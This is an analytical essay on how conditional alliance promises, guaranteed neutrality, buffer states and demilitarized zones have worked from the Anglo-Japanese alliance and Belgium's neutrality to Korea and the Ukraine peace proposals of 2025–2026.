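France had been Russia's ally since the 1890s. In March 1902 the two governments replied with a declaration of their own, but it committed them only to consult if other powers or new disturbances in China threatened their interests. When Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur in February 1904, France stayed neutral. Joining Russia would have meant war with Britain, which had the strongest navy in the world and could have cut France off from its colonies. France and Britain were already negotiating over their colonial disputes, and they signed the Entente Cordiale on 8 April. One reason they finished the talks was that they feared their allies might drag them into a war with each other.

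Historians disagree about how much the clause did to keep France neutral. France's alliance with Russia was directed against Germany and did not oblige France to fight Japan. A war in Asia would also have weakened France on the Rhine, so it might well have stayed neutral without Britain's promise. France's willingness to threaten Japan alongside Russia in 1895 is some evidence that the clause mattered. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 1895 demand required no fighting, Germany took part in it, and France was not yet close to an agreement with Britain.

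It is also uncertain whether Britain would have kept its word. Its ministers did not much want to fight France for Japan's sake, but refusing would have lost them their only ally and much of their influence in East Asia. The French foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, could not count on a refusal. Given the figures in the game, a chance of somewhat more than one in three that Britain would fight was enough to keep France out.

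Historians also disagree about whether the clause helped cause the war. It assured Japan that it would probably face Russia alone, and some think this made Japan's leaders readier to attack. Others give more weight to the failure of the Russian–Japanese talks over Manchuria and Korea, and to Japan's fear that Russia would be stronger once it had completed the Trans-Siberian Railway. The two explanations are compatible, since Japan could have had its own reasons for war and still have waited for a promise that made the war less dangerous.

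The treaty did not define what it meant to join in hostilities. French banks lent Russia money, and in 1904 and 1905 a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan spent more than two months anchored off Madagascar, then a French colony. In April 1905 it stopped at Cam Ranh Bay in French Indochina. Japan protested, and Britain pressed France to move the fleet on. France pointed out that its rules set no time limit on ordinary visits by belligerent warships. The French authorities asked the fleet to leave, and it moved to another bay a little way up the coast. Because the treaty's wording was loose, Britain could treat all this as a breach of neutrality rather than an act of war, but France could also give its ally a good deal of help. A precise definition would have ruled out more of that help, but it might also have obliged Britain to go to war because a Russian fleet had used a French harbour.

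### The Dogger Bank inquiry

The same fleet had nearly caused a war between Britain and Russia at the start of its voyage. On the night of 21 October 1904, near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, its crews mistook British trawlers from Hull for Japanese torpedo boats and opened fire. They sank one trawler, killed two fishermen and hit some of their own ships. British newspapers demanded retaliation. The Royal Navy prepared for battle and sent cruisers to shadow the Russians down the coast of Spain.

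The conditional promise gave no protection here. It was meant to deter France from joining Russia, but now Britain might enter the war because of an attack on its own subjects. France would then have had to choose between Russia, its ally, and Britain, its new friend. French and Russian staff officers had discussed a war against Britain only a few years earlier, so Delcassé had good reason to press Britain and Russia to settle.

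Within a week Russia had expressed regret, promised compensation and accepted an international inquiry. Four of its officers stayed at Vigo, in Spain, to give evidence, and the fleet sailed on. The governments used a procedure from the Hague Convention of 1899, which let a commission establish the facts of a dispute while diplomacy continued. They went beyond the convention by also asking the commission to say who was to blame. Admirals from Britain, Russia, France and the United States chose an Austro-Hungarian admiral as the fifth member. The five met in Paris, with the French admiral presiding.

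The commission reported in February 1905. The majority found that no torpedo boats had been present and that the firing was unjustified. They held the Russian commander, Admiral Rozhestvensky, responsible, but added that this cast no discredit on his military qualities or his humanity. That made the finding easier for Russia to accept, and Russia paid about £65,000. The report came four months after the firing, while the wider war was still going on, compared with the ten years between the *Alabama*'s sailing and the arbitrators' ruling.

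The inquiry probably helped most before it heard any evidence, because once both governments had agreed to wait for the facts, neither had to back down in public over what had happened that night. Historians differ over how close the two countries came to war, but both governments were looking for a way out. The British cabinet did not want a war, and Russia could hardly take on a second enemy.

### When one entry becomes two

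If France had joined Russia in 1904 and Britain had kept its promise to fight alongside Japan, a war over Manchuria would have spread to the English Channel. A conditional promise makes an outside country less likely to join a war, but if one joins anyway, the promise brings in another.

By a rough calculation, the promise reduces the expected number of new belligerents only if it more than halves the chance that a first outsider enters. Suppose that without the promise there is a 30 percent chance that one outsider enters, and the other stays out regardless. The war then gains 0.3 belligerents on average. If the second outsider always follows the first under the promise, the average falls to 0.2 when the promise cuts the chance of a first entry to 10 percent, but rises to 0.4 when it cuts the chance only to 20 percent. Even if the average falls, the worst case may be worse, because the two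 newcomers also fight each other. A promise can easily fail to reduce the chance enough if it specifies the wrong trigger or the joiner hears about it too late.

In a new treaty in August 1905, Britain and Japan replaced the clause with a promise to help each other against an unprovoked attack by even a single power. Japan cited a later version of the alliance when it declared war on Germany in August 1914, although Germany had attacked neither ally in Asia and Britain had asked only for limited naval help.

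## Neutrality guaranteed by the great powers

Guaranteed neutrality, also called neutralization, is permanent neutrality under a treaty that other powers promise to uphold. The neutral country is usually small and lies between rivals, each of which would rather leave it alone than see the other use it. If the guarantors punish whoever enters, they add the penalty that lowered the threshold in the game between two outsiders.

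The neutral country gives up some of its freedom in return for this protection. According to *The Neutralization of States* (Littell, 1920), it may fight only to defend itself and may not promise to defend anyone else. It cannot guarantee another country's neutrality either, so the powers excused Belgium from guaranteeing Luxembourg's neutrality in 1867. Lawyers disagreed about whether it could accept a promise of help without giving one in return. The restrictions could extend to trade. When France and Belgium discussed a customs union in the early 1840s, Britain asked Prussia, Austria and Russia to help oppose it, and the union was never formed.

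The guarantors must at least respect the country's neutrality themselves. Any further obligations depend on the treaty, and the wording varied a good deal.

| Country | What the other powers promised | What the neutral had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland, 1815 | To recognize its neutrality and guarantee its territory | Stay neutral, with its own army |
| Belgium, 1839 | To guarantee its independence and neutrality | Stay neutral and, as Belgium understood it, defend itself |
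| Luxembourg, 1867 | To respect its neutrality, under a "collective guarantee" | Stay neutral, demolish its fortress and keep only enough troops for public order |
| Laos, 1962 | To respect its neutrality and consult one another about any breach | Stay out of alliances and allow no foreign bases |

The Swiss arrangement dates from the Congress of Vienna, where eight powers acknowledged Switzerland's neutrality and added to its territory. They wanted a country strong enough to keep France and Austria apart in the Alps. *Neutralization as a Movement in International Law* (Graham, 1927) quotes the lawyer Gordon Sherman, who pointed out that the powers recognized the neutrality but, strictly speaking, guaranteed only the territory.

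In the Moscow memorandum of April 1955, Austria's leaders promised the Soviet Union that their country would be neutral "like Switzerland" if the four occupying powers left. A chapter on Switzerland and Austria published by E-International Relations explains that the Austrians did not want an international agreement to impose neutrality on them. They therefore kept it out of the treaty that restored their sovereignty in May, and their parliament adopted it by constitutional law on 26 October. Austria then asked other states to accept or at least acknowledge its neutrality. The memorandum also mentioned a possible four-power guarantee of Austrian territory, but the powers never gave one. The chapter nevertheless calls both countries' neutrality legally guaranteed. On a stricter view, states that recognized Austria's neutrality must respect it but have no duty to fight for it.

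### Luxembourg and the collective guarantee

A several guarantee obliges each power to act even if the others refuse. The British government argued in 1867 that a collective guarantee doesn't oblige any of the powers to act unless all do.

Luxembourg belonged to the king of the Netherlands, but Prussian troops had garrisoned its fortress for the German Confederation, which broke up in 1866. Napoleon III tried to buy the country, and Prussia threatened war to stop him. At a conference in London the powers agreed to neutralize it instead. Britain's draft treaty contained no guarantee. Prussia objected, and according to Graham so did most of the others. The final treaty of 11 May 1867 placed Luxembourg's neutrality under the "collective guarantee" of all the signatories except Belgium.

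Hansard's *Duchy of Luxemburg the Conference* records that the prime minister, Lord Derby, soon assured the House of Lords that this gave Britain no "special and separate duty" to enforce the treaty. In July he explained that if the guarantors disagreed, nobody could call on any one of them to fight. Oakes and Mowat (1918), who print the treaties of 1839 and 1867, conclude that such a guarantee might be worthless if a single signatory disregarded it.

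Suppose each of the seven powers that guaranteed Luxembourg would act with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. Help is almost certain if one power is enough, but if all seven must act, the probability is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48 percent. That probability falls to zero if the invader is one of the seven, and the two countries most likely to invade Luxembourg were both guarantors.

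Critics noticed this at once. Hansard records one member of Parliament saying that an earlier British proposal would oblige nobody to defend Luxembourg except against a small power outside the treaty, or perhaps the Emperor of China. The Spectator argued that Britain had either pretended to give a guarantee or taken on a more dangerous duty than it had towards Belgium. It reported that Derby later retreated a little, still denying any technical duty to act if another guarantor broke its word but leaving open whether there might be a moral one. Littell rejects Derby's reading and argues that a collective guarantee was meant to be stronger than an ordinary one. He also finds it hard to see why Britain would have signed a treaty that required it merely to leave Luxembourg alone, since British troops could hardly have reached it.

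The treaty was most likely meant to end a crisis. Prussia could withdraw its garrison without handing the fortress to France, and Napoleon could drop the purchase because the Prussians were leaving. Neither needed to believe that Britain would fight for Luxembourg. In December 1870, during the Franco-Prussian War, Bismarck complained that the French had used Luxembourg's railways and said Prussia no longer felt bound by its neutrality. Austria replied that it was up to the signatories to investigate. Prussia was winning by then and had little need of Luxembourg, and in January Bismarck told Britain that the king did not intend to renounce the treaty.

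### Belgium in 1870

After Belgium revolted against the Dutch, the great powers made it "an Independent and perpetually Neutral State" by the treaty of 19 April 1839. Britain, France, Austria, Prussia and Russia guaranteed the treaty's articles, but the treaty did not state what a guarantor had to do or whether it had to act alone. Oakes and Mowat consider the obligation individual, whereas *A Popular History of The Great War* calls it collective and mentions that ministers asked the government's law officers about it in 1870.

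They had reason to ask, because late that July Bismarck had leaked an old draft treaty under which Prussia would have helped France to take Belgium. On 30 July Gladstone's government proposed the same new agreement to both belligerents, as Hansard records, instead of relying on the wording of the 1839 treaty. Prussia signed on 9 August and France on 11 August.

These matching treaties promised each belligerent British help if the other violated Belgian neutrality. Under the *Treaty between Her Majesty and the King of Prussia*, published in The London Gazette, Britain would use its army and navy to defend that neutrality but did not undertake to join the war's general operations beyond Belgium's borders. Both treaties were to last until a year after the peace, when the treaty of 1839 would again be the only one in force.

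The extra year probably mattered to Gladstone. Littell argues that he feared the winner might take Belgium as part of the settlement, which a promise that lapsed when the fighting stopped would not have prevented. The geographical limit made the promise easier for Britain to keep, and therefore more believable, while a belligerent that invaded Belgium would still have had to fight a new enemy there.

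Both sides kept to the agreement, but neither had much reason to break it. The French hoped to cross the Rhine into southern Germany, and the Germans could attack through Lorraine and Alsace. France had promised to respect Belgian neutrality before it declared war, and Prussia had given a similar assurance. The greatest danger came at Sedan, a few miles from the frontier. The Prussian chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had ordered his troops to follow the French into Belgium if the Belgians did not disarm them immediately. Most of the French army surrendered instead, and the Belgians interned those who crossed. The treaties made an invasion riskier, but neither army needed to invade, so the treaties probably mattered more as insurance against a bargain over Belgium than as a restraint on the campaign.

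### Belgium in 1914

After 1871 France built a line of fortresses along its new border with Germany. German planners concluded that they could not break through it fast enough and would have to go round it through Belgium. Germany, one of the guarantors of Belgian neutrality, now had much more to gain from breaking the guarantee, although the guarantee itself had not changed.

Belgium's experience shows why it is hard for a neutral to prepare for its most likely attacker and still look impartial. In 1906 its chief of staff discussed with the British military attaché how 100,000 British troops might help if Germany attacked. The attaché suggested that a guarantor could send troops without an invitation, but the Belgian government insisted that its consent was required. Belgium held no such talks with Germany about a British or French attack. After occupying Brussels in August 1914, the Germans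 published the records of the British talks as proof that Belgium had taken sides. The records cannot have been the reason for the invasion, because the Germans found them afterwards.

On 31 July 1914, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, asked France and Germany whether they would respect Belgian neutrality. France said yes and Germany would not commit itself. German troops occupied Luxembourg on 2 August, and that evening Germany gave Belgium twelve hours to agree to let the German army through. Belgium refused, and the army crossed the frontier on 4 August. That day the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, admitted to the Reichstag that this broke international law. Britain demanded a withdrawal and went to war at eleven that night.

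Britain had not gone to war over Luxembourg two days earlier. According to Littell, Grey distinguished the two cases much as Derby had. He held that Britain had to uphold Belgium's neutrality even if it acted alone, but Luxembourg's only together with the other guarantors. Britain also had a stronger interest in defending Belgium, which has a coast facing England, than landlocked Luxembourg, so the contrast does not prove that the wording of the guarantees mattered.

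Of the five guarantors of 1839, Germany had invaded Belgium, and Austria-Hungary declared war on it on 28 August. France and Russia were already fighting Germany. Only Britain's entry can be attributed to the guarantee, and Britain brought its empire in as well. No clause like that of 1870 confined British operations to Belgium. A promise intended to keep wars out of Belgium thus helped turn a continental war into a world war.

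Britain might have entered the war even if Germany had not invaded Belgium. On 2 August, before the Belgian crisis peaked, the cabinet promised to protect the French coast against the German fleet. When Grey addressed Parliament the next day, he relied chiefly on British interests, as Littell notes. But many Liberal ministers opposed fighting for France. The invasion of Belgium gave them a reason to support the war, and only two left the cabinet. Without the invasion, Britain would probably have entered later or with a divided government.

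### Would a clearer promise have deterred Germany?

Grey's critics, among them the historian Luigi Albertini, argue that he should have told Germany much sooner that Britain would fight. Whether an earlier warning would have stopped Germany depends on how likely the Germans thought British entry was and how much harm they expected from it. Suppose that marching through Belgium was worth 4 to Germany and that British entry would do it 5 in harm on the same scale. Germany would then go ahead if it put the chance of British entry below 80 percent, and an unmistakable British commitment would stop it. If the harm were only 3, Germany would go ahead even if it were certain that Britain would fight.

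There is good evidence that Germany's civilian leaders cared whether Britain would fight. On 29 July Bethmann asked Britain to stay neutral, and offered to take no French territory in Europe. He began urging Austria to accept mediation after he received Grey's warning that night that Britain might not stand aside. On 1 August a mistaken report suggested that Britain might keep France out of the war. The Kaiser wanted to halt the advance in the west and send the whole army against Russia, until London corrected the report a few hours later.

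The soldiers were less impressed. The younger Moltke, the chief of staff, had long assumed that Britain would probably fight, but he expected a short war in which its small army could do little. In 1913 the general staff had stopped preparing an alternative plan for a campaign mainly in the east, and Moltke told the Kaiser on 1 August that nobody could improvise one. He had drafted the demand to Belgium on 26 July, five days before Grey asked his question.

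Grey also probably could not have promised more. On 29 July the cabinet discussed Belgium and concluded that Britain's response to an invasion would be a matter of policy rather than legal obligation. Most ministers would not yet have agreed to fight, and a firm promise to France might have made Russia less willing to compromise. A promise limited to Belgium would have carried less of that risk, and Gladstone's treaties offered a model. But those treaties required both belligerents to sign, and in 1914 Germany was planning to invade Belgium.

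A blunt British warning in late July might therefore have led Bethmann to restrain Austria sooner and so prevented the war. It is much less likely to have kept the German army out of Belgium once war with France had begun. To do that, Britain would have had to convince German planners years earlier that it could hurt them badly, which would probably have taken a much larger army as well as a clearer promise.

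The Treaty of Versailles ended the neutral status of Belgium and Luxembourg, according to Graham, but left Switzerland's in place.

### Laos in 1962

Laos bordered both North and South Vietnam, and by 1960 it was in a civil war. The United States backed the right-wing forces, while North Vietnam and the Soviet Union backed the communist Pathet Lao. After a conference lasting more than a year, Laos and thirteen other states signed a declaration on its neutrality at Geneva on 23 July 1962. The other thirteen were the United States, the Soviet Union, China, Britain, France, the two Vietnams, India, Canada, Poland, Burma, Cambodia and Thailand.

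The thirteen agreed to keep their troops out and not to use Laotian territory to interfere in other countries. If anyone broke the agreement, they would consult Laos and one another. Nobody promised to defend Laos, so the declaration was weaker than the Belgian treaty. The American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, had hoped for more. *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord* quotes him telling President Kennedy in February that neutralization depended on effective enforcement "machinery".

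A commission of Indians, Canadians and Poles monitored compliance. Foreign troops were to leave by 7 October through fixed checkpoints, where inspectors would count them. The inspectors counted 666 Americans and only 40 North Vietnamese. American intelligence believed that several thousand North Vietnamese soldiers stayed behind, many near the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the supply route to South Vietnam. North Vietnam had never admitted having troops in the country.

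The commission could do little about this. It needed the Laotian government's agreement to investigate, and the Pathet Lao belonged to that government and kept inspectors out of much of the territory it held. Findings on serious breaches also had to be unanimous, so the Polish or the Canadian member could block them. Inspectors recorded the troops who left through a checkpoint, but they would have had to search the jungle to find those who had stayed.

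The United States withdrew its military advisers, but the Central Intelligence Agency kept supplying a Hmong army in the highlands and expanded its help as the communist troops stayed. By 1964, American aircraft were bombing communist positions in Laos. Both sides still claimed to respect the country's neutrality and hid as much of their involvement as they could.

The government that was supposed to be neutral had also broken down. The coalition of June 1962 gave seven cabinet seats to neutralists and four each to the right, the Pathet Lao and people of no party, according to Country Studies. Each faction kept its own troops. In April 1963 an assassin killed the foreign minister, a neutralist close to the Pathet Lao, and the Pathet Lao ministers soon left the capital. Soviet diplomats had privately assured the Americans that they would ensure the communist side complied, but Moscow had little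 hold over Hanoi, which needed the Trail for its war in the south.

The declaration may have helped to keep large American ground forces out of Laos. But Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had already agreed in June 1961, before it was signed, that the country should be neutral, and neither wanted to fight the other over it. North Vietnam had a strong reason to use Laotian territory and continued to do so after the declaration.

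### Conditions for success

Cyril Black, Richard Falk, Klaus Knorr and Oran Young studied these cases in *Neutralization and World Politics* (1968), when some Americans hoped to neutralize South Vietnam as well. They looked for a neutral state that wants the status and is stable at home, guarantors with little at stake there, and a way for others to detect breaches. Littell had written earlier that neutralization suits only small states that claim no territory from their neighbours.

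Laos met almost none of these conditions. Its prime minister wanted neutrality, but the armed factions on either side of him wanted to control the country, and one signatory needed Laotian territory and could hide troops there.

Belgium is harder to fit to these conditions. The Belgians had not asked for neutrality, and their king wrote in 1856 that the powers had imposed it on them, yet they fought for it in 1914. Belgium was stable, and a German invasion would be obvious. In 1870 it met every condition except perhaps the first. By 1914 the only important change was in what Germany stood to gain, so a guarantee can fail even when neither the neutral country nor the treaty has changed.

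The guarantors may also agree among themselves to end the neutrality. In 1815 Austria, Prussia and Russia made Cracow a neutral free city under their protection. In 1846 Austria annexed it with the consent of the other two, on the grounds that Cracow had not stayed neutral. Britain and France protested but took no further action.

Neighbours also have little reason to invade the countries that meet these conditions. Neither side invaded Switzerland in the world wars, but it had a large army and difficult terrain, and it was more useful to Germany as a trading partner than as a battlefield. Austria had no guarantee, and the two blocs still left it alone during the Cold War, though they never fought the European war that would have tested its neutrality.

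## Buffer states and demilitarized zones

A buffer state is an independent state lying between two rivals. Being a buffer depends on location and being neutral depends on legal status, so a state can be one without the other. Poland in the 1930s was a buffer between Germany and the Soviet Union but was allied with France. Ireland was neutral in the Second World War but did not lie between the belligerents. Belgium before 1914 was both. A demilitarized zone is territory that the parties have agreed to keep free of armed forces. It usually has no government of its own that one side could bribe or overthrow, but it also has no army to slow an invader.

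A buffer between two rivals mainly gives each of them time to respond to an attack. An army that advances 30 km a day needs ten days to cross a buffer 300 km wide, during which the other rival can call up reservists and outsiders can try to mediate. Aircraft and missiles have shortened the warning of an attack, but not of an invasion to occupy ground. A buffer also keeps the rivals' patrols apart, so they are less likely to shoot at each other by mistake. An army that enters a buffer crosses an international frontier, which outsiders will notice.

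### Why a rival may take the buffer first

These benefits last only while the buffer stays independent. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that a buffer's position between rivals puts it in particular danger. Each rival fears that the other will conquer the buffer and gain strength and a better position. Neither can credibly promise to leave it alone, so they face a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes.

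The game between two outsiders fits two rivals with a buffer state between them if staying out means leaving the buffer alone and entering means invading it. Reassurance can protect the buffer if each rival would invade only for fear that the other will, but not if a port or a mountain pass makes the buffer worth taking whatever the other does. A capable army also makes the buffer safer, because it acts as a penalty on whoever invades.

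The rivals can also divide the buffer between them. Russia, Prussia and Austria took parts of Poland in 1772, partly to avoid a war between Austria and Russia over Russian gains from the Ottoman Empire. By 1795 they had taken the rest.

### How often buffers die

Fazal tested her argument on states since 1816. Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, an unofficial set of study notes on her article, describes her method. She counted a state as dead when it formally lost control of its foreign policy to another state. To identify buffers, she took an existing list of enduring rivals, pairs of states with a long record of military disputes. She drew lines between the outer borders of each pair and counted any state inside the area as a buffer, unless an ocean separated the rivals. Poland, Belgium, Korea and Jordan qualified at some point.

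In the notes, 50 of 202 states died, 35 of them violently. Fazal's *State Death* (2007) reports that nearly half the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist. The share is lower among the 202 because many of them were founded much later and few states have died since 1945.

Fazal used event history analysis, which estimates how a state's characteristics affect its risk of dying in a given year if it has survived until then. According to the notes, after adjusting for differences in power, alliances and period, buffers had about 2.4 times the risk of violent death that other states had, and about 3.1 times the risk of any kind of death. If an ordinary state had a 0.2 percent risk of violent death each year, its chance of dying violently within a century would be 18 percent, and a buffer's would be 38 percent. Fazal reports that the difference is statistically significant, but the notes give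 no margin of error. The estimate rests on only 35 violent deaths, so the true ratio could be quite different from 2.4.

Power and alliances made little difference to a state's risk of violent death. The date mattered far more. After 1945 the risk was about 6 percent of what it had been. Fazal's book attributes this to a norm against conquest that the United States has upheld, and warns that violent state death could become common again if American power or preferences changed. Two other possible reasons are the stability of a world with two superpowers and the rising cost of occupying a country. These explanations are hard to separate in the data because several things changed at once in 1945. A buffer state can also survive and still suffer terribly, as Laos did in the 1960s.

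Territorial disputes might explain why buffers die, with their position mattering little. Fazal identified buffers from their neighbours' military disputes, which are often over land. A territorial dispute could turn two states into rivals, making the country between them a buffer, and also put that country's own land at risk. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death.

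Lemke (2025), in *How States Die*, tests the two explanations against each other. He also studies "territorial contenders", such as Somaliland, which control territory and people but lack diplomatic recognition. The data on them go back to 1810, according to Gleditsch's review of the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo. In the chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke finds strong support for the idea that buffers are more likely to die, and none for the idea that territorial disagreements cause both buffer status and death. He also finds that buffers lose more wars, which accounts for part of their higher risk. These findings considerably strengthen Fazal's argument, because they support it in a much larger set of cases and against the most plausible alternative.

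Neither Fazal nor Lemke tested whether a buffer keeps its neighbours from fighting each other. That question is separate from the one they studied, and all four combinations of yes and no answers to the two have occurred.

| | The rivals did not fight each other | The rivals fought each other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The buffer survived** | Afghanistan, 1885 | Belgium, 1870 |
| **The buffer died** | Poland, 1795 | Korea, 1904–1910 |

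Japan and Russia went to war in 1904 partly over Korea, which Japan made a protectorate in 1905 and annexed in 1910. To test whether buffers prevent such wars, a researcher would have to compare rivals separated by a buffer with similar rivals that share a border. Such pairs are hard to find because states that share a border usually have more to quarrel about.

### Afghanistan between Britain and Russia

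A buffer state can build confidence between rivals if each sees the other leaving it alone. If its government is too weak to keep either of them out, it may instead become a power vacuum that each expects the other to fill. Rajan Menon and Jack Snyder named both possibilities in the title of their 2017 article, *Buffer Zones: Anachronism, Power Vacuum, or Confidence Builder?* Afghanistan, which lay between British India and the Russian Empire, was an example of each at different times.

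A Russian envoy reached Kabul in December 1837, and Britain feared that Russia would soon control Afghanistan. In 1839 a British army invaded and restored a former ruler. An uprising drove the army out in the winter of 1841–42, and most of the Kabul garrison died on the retreat.

In 1873 Britain and Russia agreed that Afghanistan lay outside Russia's sphere of influence. But in 1878, when the two were close to war over the Balkans, Russia sent another mission to Kabul. Britain insisted that the emir receive a British mission too. His officers turned it back at the frontier, and Britain invaded again. Russia had sent no army on either occasion, but Britain didn't trust the emir to keep the Russians out.

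The arrangement that followed was more stable. From 1880 a new emir, Abdur Rahman, let Britain control his foreign relations in return for a subsidy and a promise of help against unprovoked attack, and British troops went home. The emir built up an army and brutally forced the rest of the country to obey him, which left less of a power vacuum for outsiders to fill.

But the northern frontier was still unmarked. On 30 March 1885 Russian troops attacked an Afghan force at the oasis of Panjdeh and killed several hundred men. Gladstone asked Parliament for £11 million, much of it to prepare for war with Russia. The emir, who was visiting the viceroy of India, made light of the loss. He did not want a British army crossing his country to defend it. In the settlement Russia kept Panjdeh, the Afghans kept a disputed pass, and British and Russian officers jointly marked the frontier. In 1895 the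 two powers also gave Afghanistan the Wakhan corridor, a narrow strip of mountains, so that their empires would not touch.

The buffer probably did some good in 1885. The dead were Afghans rather than British soldiers, so Britain could accept a compromise more easily, and the marked frontier made a similar clash less likely. But other things also restrained Britain and Russia. A war in Central Asia would have been very expensive for both. They settled their remaining differences over Afghanistan in 1907, when Russia had recently lost a war to Japan and both powers were worried about Germany.

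Afghanistan gave up control of its foreign policy under this arrangement. By Fazal's definition of state death, a country without that control hardly counts as surviving. The standard list of states that researchers use for such studies includes Afghanistan only from 1920, after it had regained control of its foreign relations. One of the best-known successful buffers is therefore missing from the data for the period when it succeeded.

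### Demilitarized zones and ceasefires

Page Fortna's *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) examines whether the terms of a ceasefire affect how long peace lasts. She expected good terms to make a new attack less attractive, reduce each side's uncertainty about the other's plans and keep accidents under control. A demilitarized zone helps somewhat with all three. Troops lose the advantage of surprise if they move into it, and keeping them out makes accidental exchanges of fire less likely.

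Fortna compared ceasefires in wars between states since 1945 and found that stronger agreements lasted longer, even after allowing for how decisive the victory was, how costly the war had been and how strong each side was. These controls matter because enemies who are tired of fighting may sign stronger agreements but would have kept the peace anyway. Demilitarized zones were among the terms that helped, along with peacekeepers, explicit guarantees by outsiders and joint commissions to settle disputes. The controls cannot capture everything that enemies know about each other's intentions, but this is better evidence than exists for most firebreaks.

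Suzanne Werner and Amy Yuen put more weight on how a ceasefire comes about. In *Making and Keeping Peace* (2005) they found that ceasefires reached under third-party pressure are more likely to fail. When the pressure eases, one side may think it can get more by fighting again.

It also matters whose land the zone takes up. The Treaty of Versailles demilitarized the Rhineland, which was entirely German, so Germany bore the whole burden of a zone that mostly protected France and Belgium. Hitler sent troops in on 7 March 1936. The violation was openly visible, and Britain and Italy had guaranteed the arrangement in 1925, but nobody made Germany withdraw.

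A visible crossing can also start a war. From 1957 a United Nations force stood on the Egyptian side of the border with Israel, and Egypt kept few troops in the Sinai desert. In May 1967 Egypt moved a large army into Sinai and told the force to leave. Israel used the three weeks' warning to mobilize and then attack first on 5 June.

The 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel again limited Egyptian forces in Sinai, most strictly near the border, and Israeli forces in a narrow strip on the other side. The two countries have not fought a war since. The limits on forces are only part of the explanation, because the treaty also returned Sinai to Egypt and both countries receive large amounts of American aid.

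### The Korean zone since 1953

The armistice of 27 July 1953, which stopped the fighting in Korea, fixed a line across the peninsula and required each side to pull its forces back two kilometres from it within 72 hours. The resulting zone is about 250 km long. According to the armistice, the zone is meant to prevent incidents that might restart the war. A joint commission of officers was to deal with violations.

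Both sides later put fortified posts and mines in the zone, and North Korea dug tunnels beneath it. In the late 1960s, raids and firefights in and around the zone killed several hundred soldiers. On 18 August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were supervising the trimming of a tree in the jointly run area at Panmunjom. Three days later, the United States sent a large force to cut the tree down while bombers flew nearby. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, sent a message of regret. The two sides then extended the dividing line through the joint area and kept their guards on opposite sides of it.

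Unlike on land, the armistice drew no line between the two sides' waters in the Yellow Sea. The United Nations Command later drew one, which North Korea rejects. Warships fought near it in 1999, 2002 and 2009. In March 2010 the South Korean corvette *Cheonan* sank with the loss of 46 sailors. Investigators led by South Korea blamed a North Korean torpedo, but the North denies responsibility. That November North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. Most of the worst clashes since the 1990s have happened where the two sides disagree about the line. The lack of an agreed line is probably only part of the reason, because these waters also can't be fortified and fishing boats move around in them.

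But the incidents at sea did not restart the war either. The zone may explain why there have been fewer clashes on land, but something else, most likely deterrence, must be stopping clashes from growing into a war. South Korea has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1953, American troops are stationed there, and North Korean artillery can reach Seoul.

The line may still affect whether outsiders would join a new war. The American treaty covers an attack on South Korea, and China's treaty of 1961 covers an attack on North Korea. If an army crossed the marked zone in force, the United States and China would both know which side had attacked, and an ally that did not want to fight for an aggressor would have a reason to stay out.

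### Proposals for Ukraine

In *Tanisha Fazal* (E-International Relations, 2014), an interview published after Russia seized Crimea, Fazal said that Ukraine could in some ways be seen as a buffer between NATO and Russia. She guessed that the West would have reacted much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country. When Russia launched a full-scale invasion in 2022, Western governments responded with far heavier sanctions and large deliveries of arms.

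In spring 2022, Russian and Ukrainian negotiators drafted a treaty to make Ukraine permanently neutral, with Russia as one of the guarantors. Russia wanted the guarantors to act only if all of them agreed, which would have let it block any response under the treaty to an invasion of its own. Under Lord Derby's reading of Luxembourg's guarantee, Luxembourg had much the same lack of protection against an invading guarantor.

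Later proposals have combined neutrality with a demilitarized zone. The American 28-point plan of November 2025 would have required Ukraine to rule out NATO membership in its constitution, limit its army to 600,000 people, and withdraw from the part of Donetsk province it still held. That area would have become a demilitarized buffer recognized internationally as Russian and, as in the Rhineland, would have lain entirely on land held by one side.

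Zelensky published Ukraine's counterproposal, a 20-point draft, on 23 December 2025. It raised the possibility of a free economic zone in the part of Donbas (the Donetsk and Luhansk provinces) that Ukraine controls, as Soha's *Tổng thống Ukraine đã phá vỡ một thỏa thuận "béo bở"* (2026) reported, citing Le Monde. Russian and Ukrainian forces would both pull back an agreed distance, and international forces would stop either from moving in. Ukrainians would have to approve the zone in a referendum, after a ceasefire of at least 60 days.

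In October 2026 the United States was still proposing a demilitarized zone in Donbas. Under the proposal, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), which cited The Economist, Ukraine would also give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and EU membership. A source close to Zelensky's office told Meduza that Ukraine was ready for an immediate ceasefire along the front line but would not give up territory. Putin said the land belonged to "historical Russia".

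Zelensky has not rejected every such zone. In The New Voice of Ukraine's *U.S. proposed demilitarized zones in Donbas and on Kinburn Spit* (2026), he described an American proposal for a zone on both sides of the front line. He also said Ukraine had been prepared to discuss demilitarizing part of the Kinburn Spit, on the Black Sea coast, which could stay under Ukrainian control. He reported no further progress on territory.

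Ukraine has refused Russia's broader demands for guaranteed neutrality and a smaller Ukrainian army, arguing that such limits would make it harder to deter another invasion, according to enikos.gr's *Αποκάλυψη Ζελένσκι* (2026). Sega's *САЩ поставили въпроса за отстъпване на Донбас в замяна на членство в НАТО* (2026) reported that Zelensky has also ruled out writing neutral or non-bloc status into the constitution, because Ukraine would lose its right to choose its alliances. Ukraine already had non-bloc status under a 2010 law, which was still in force when Russia took Crimea in 2014.

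Withdrawing from Donetsk would also mean abandoning defences Ukraine has been building since 2014. If Russian troops then entered the zone, the Ukrainian army would have to fight for the same ground from a worse position. It is unclear who would punish Russia for entering. Dmytro Kuleba, a former Ukrainian foreign minister, doubts that foreign troops would police the zone, according to 24 Kanal's *Иностранных войск не будет* (2026), because the front is too long and too dangerous. He does not expect monitors from the United Nations or the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe either. A zone as narrow as Korea's would leave both armies well within range of each other's drones.

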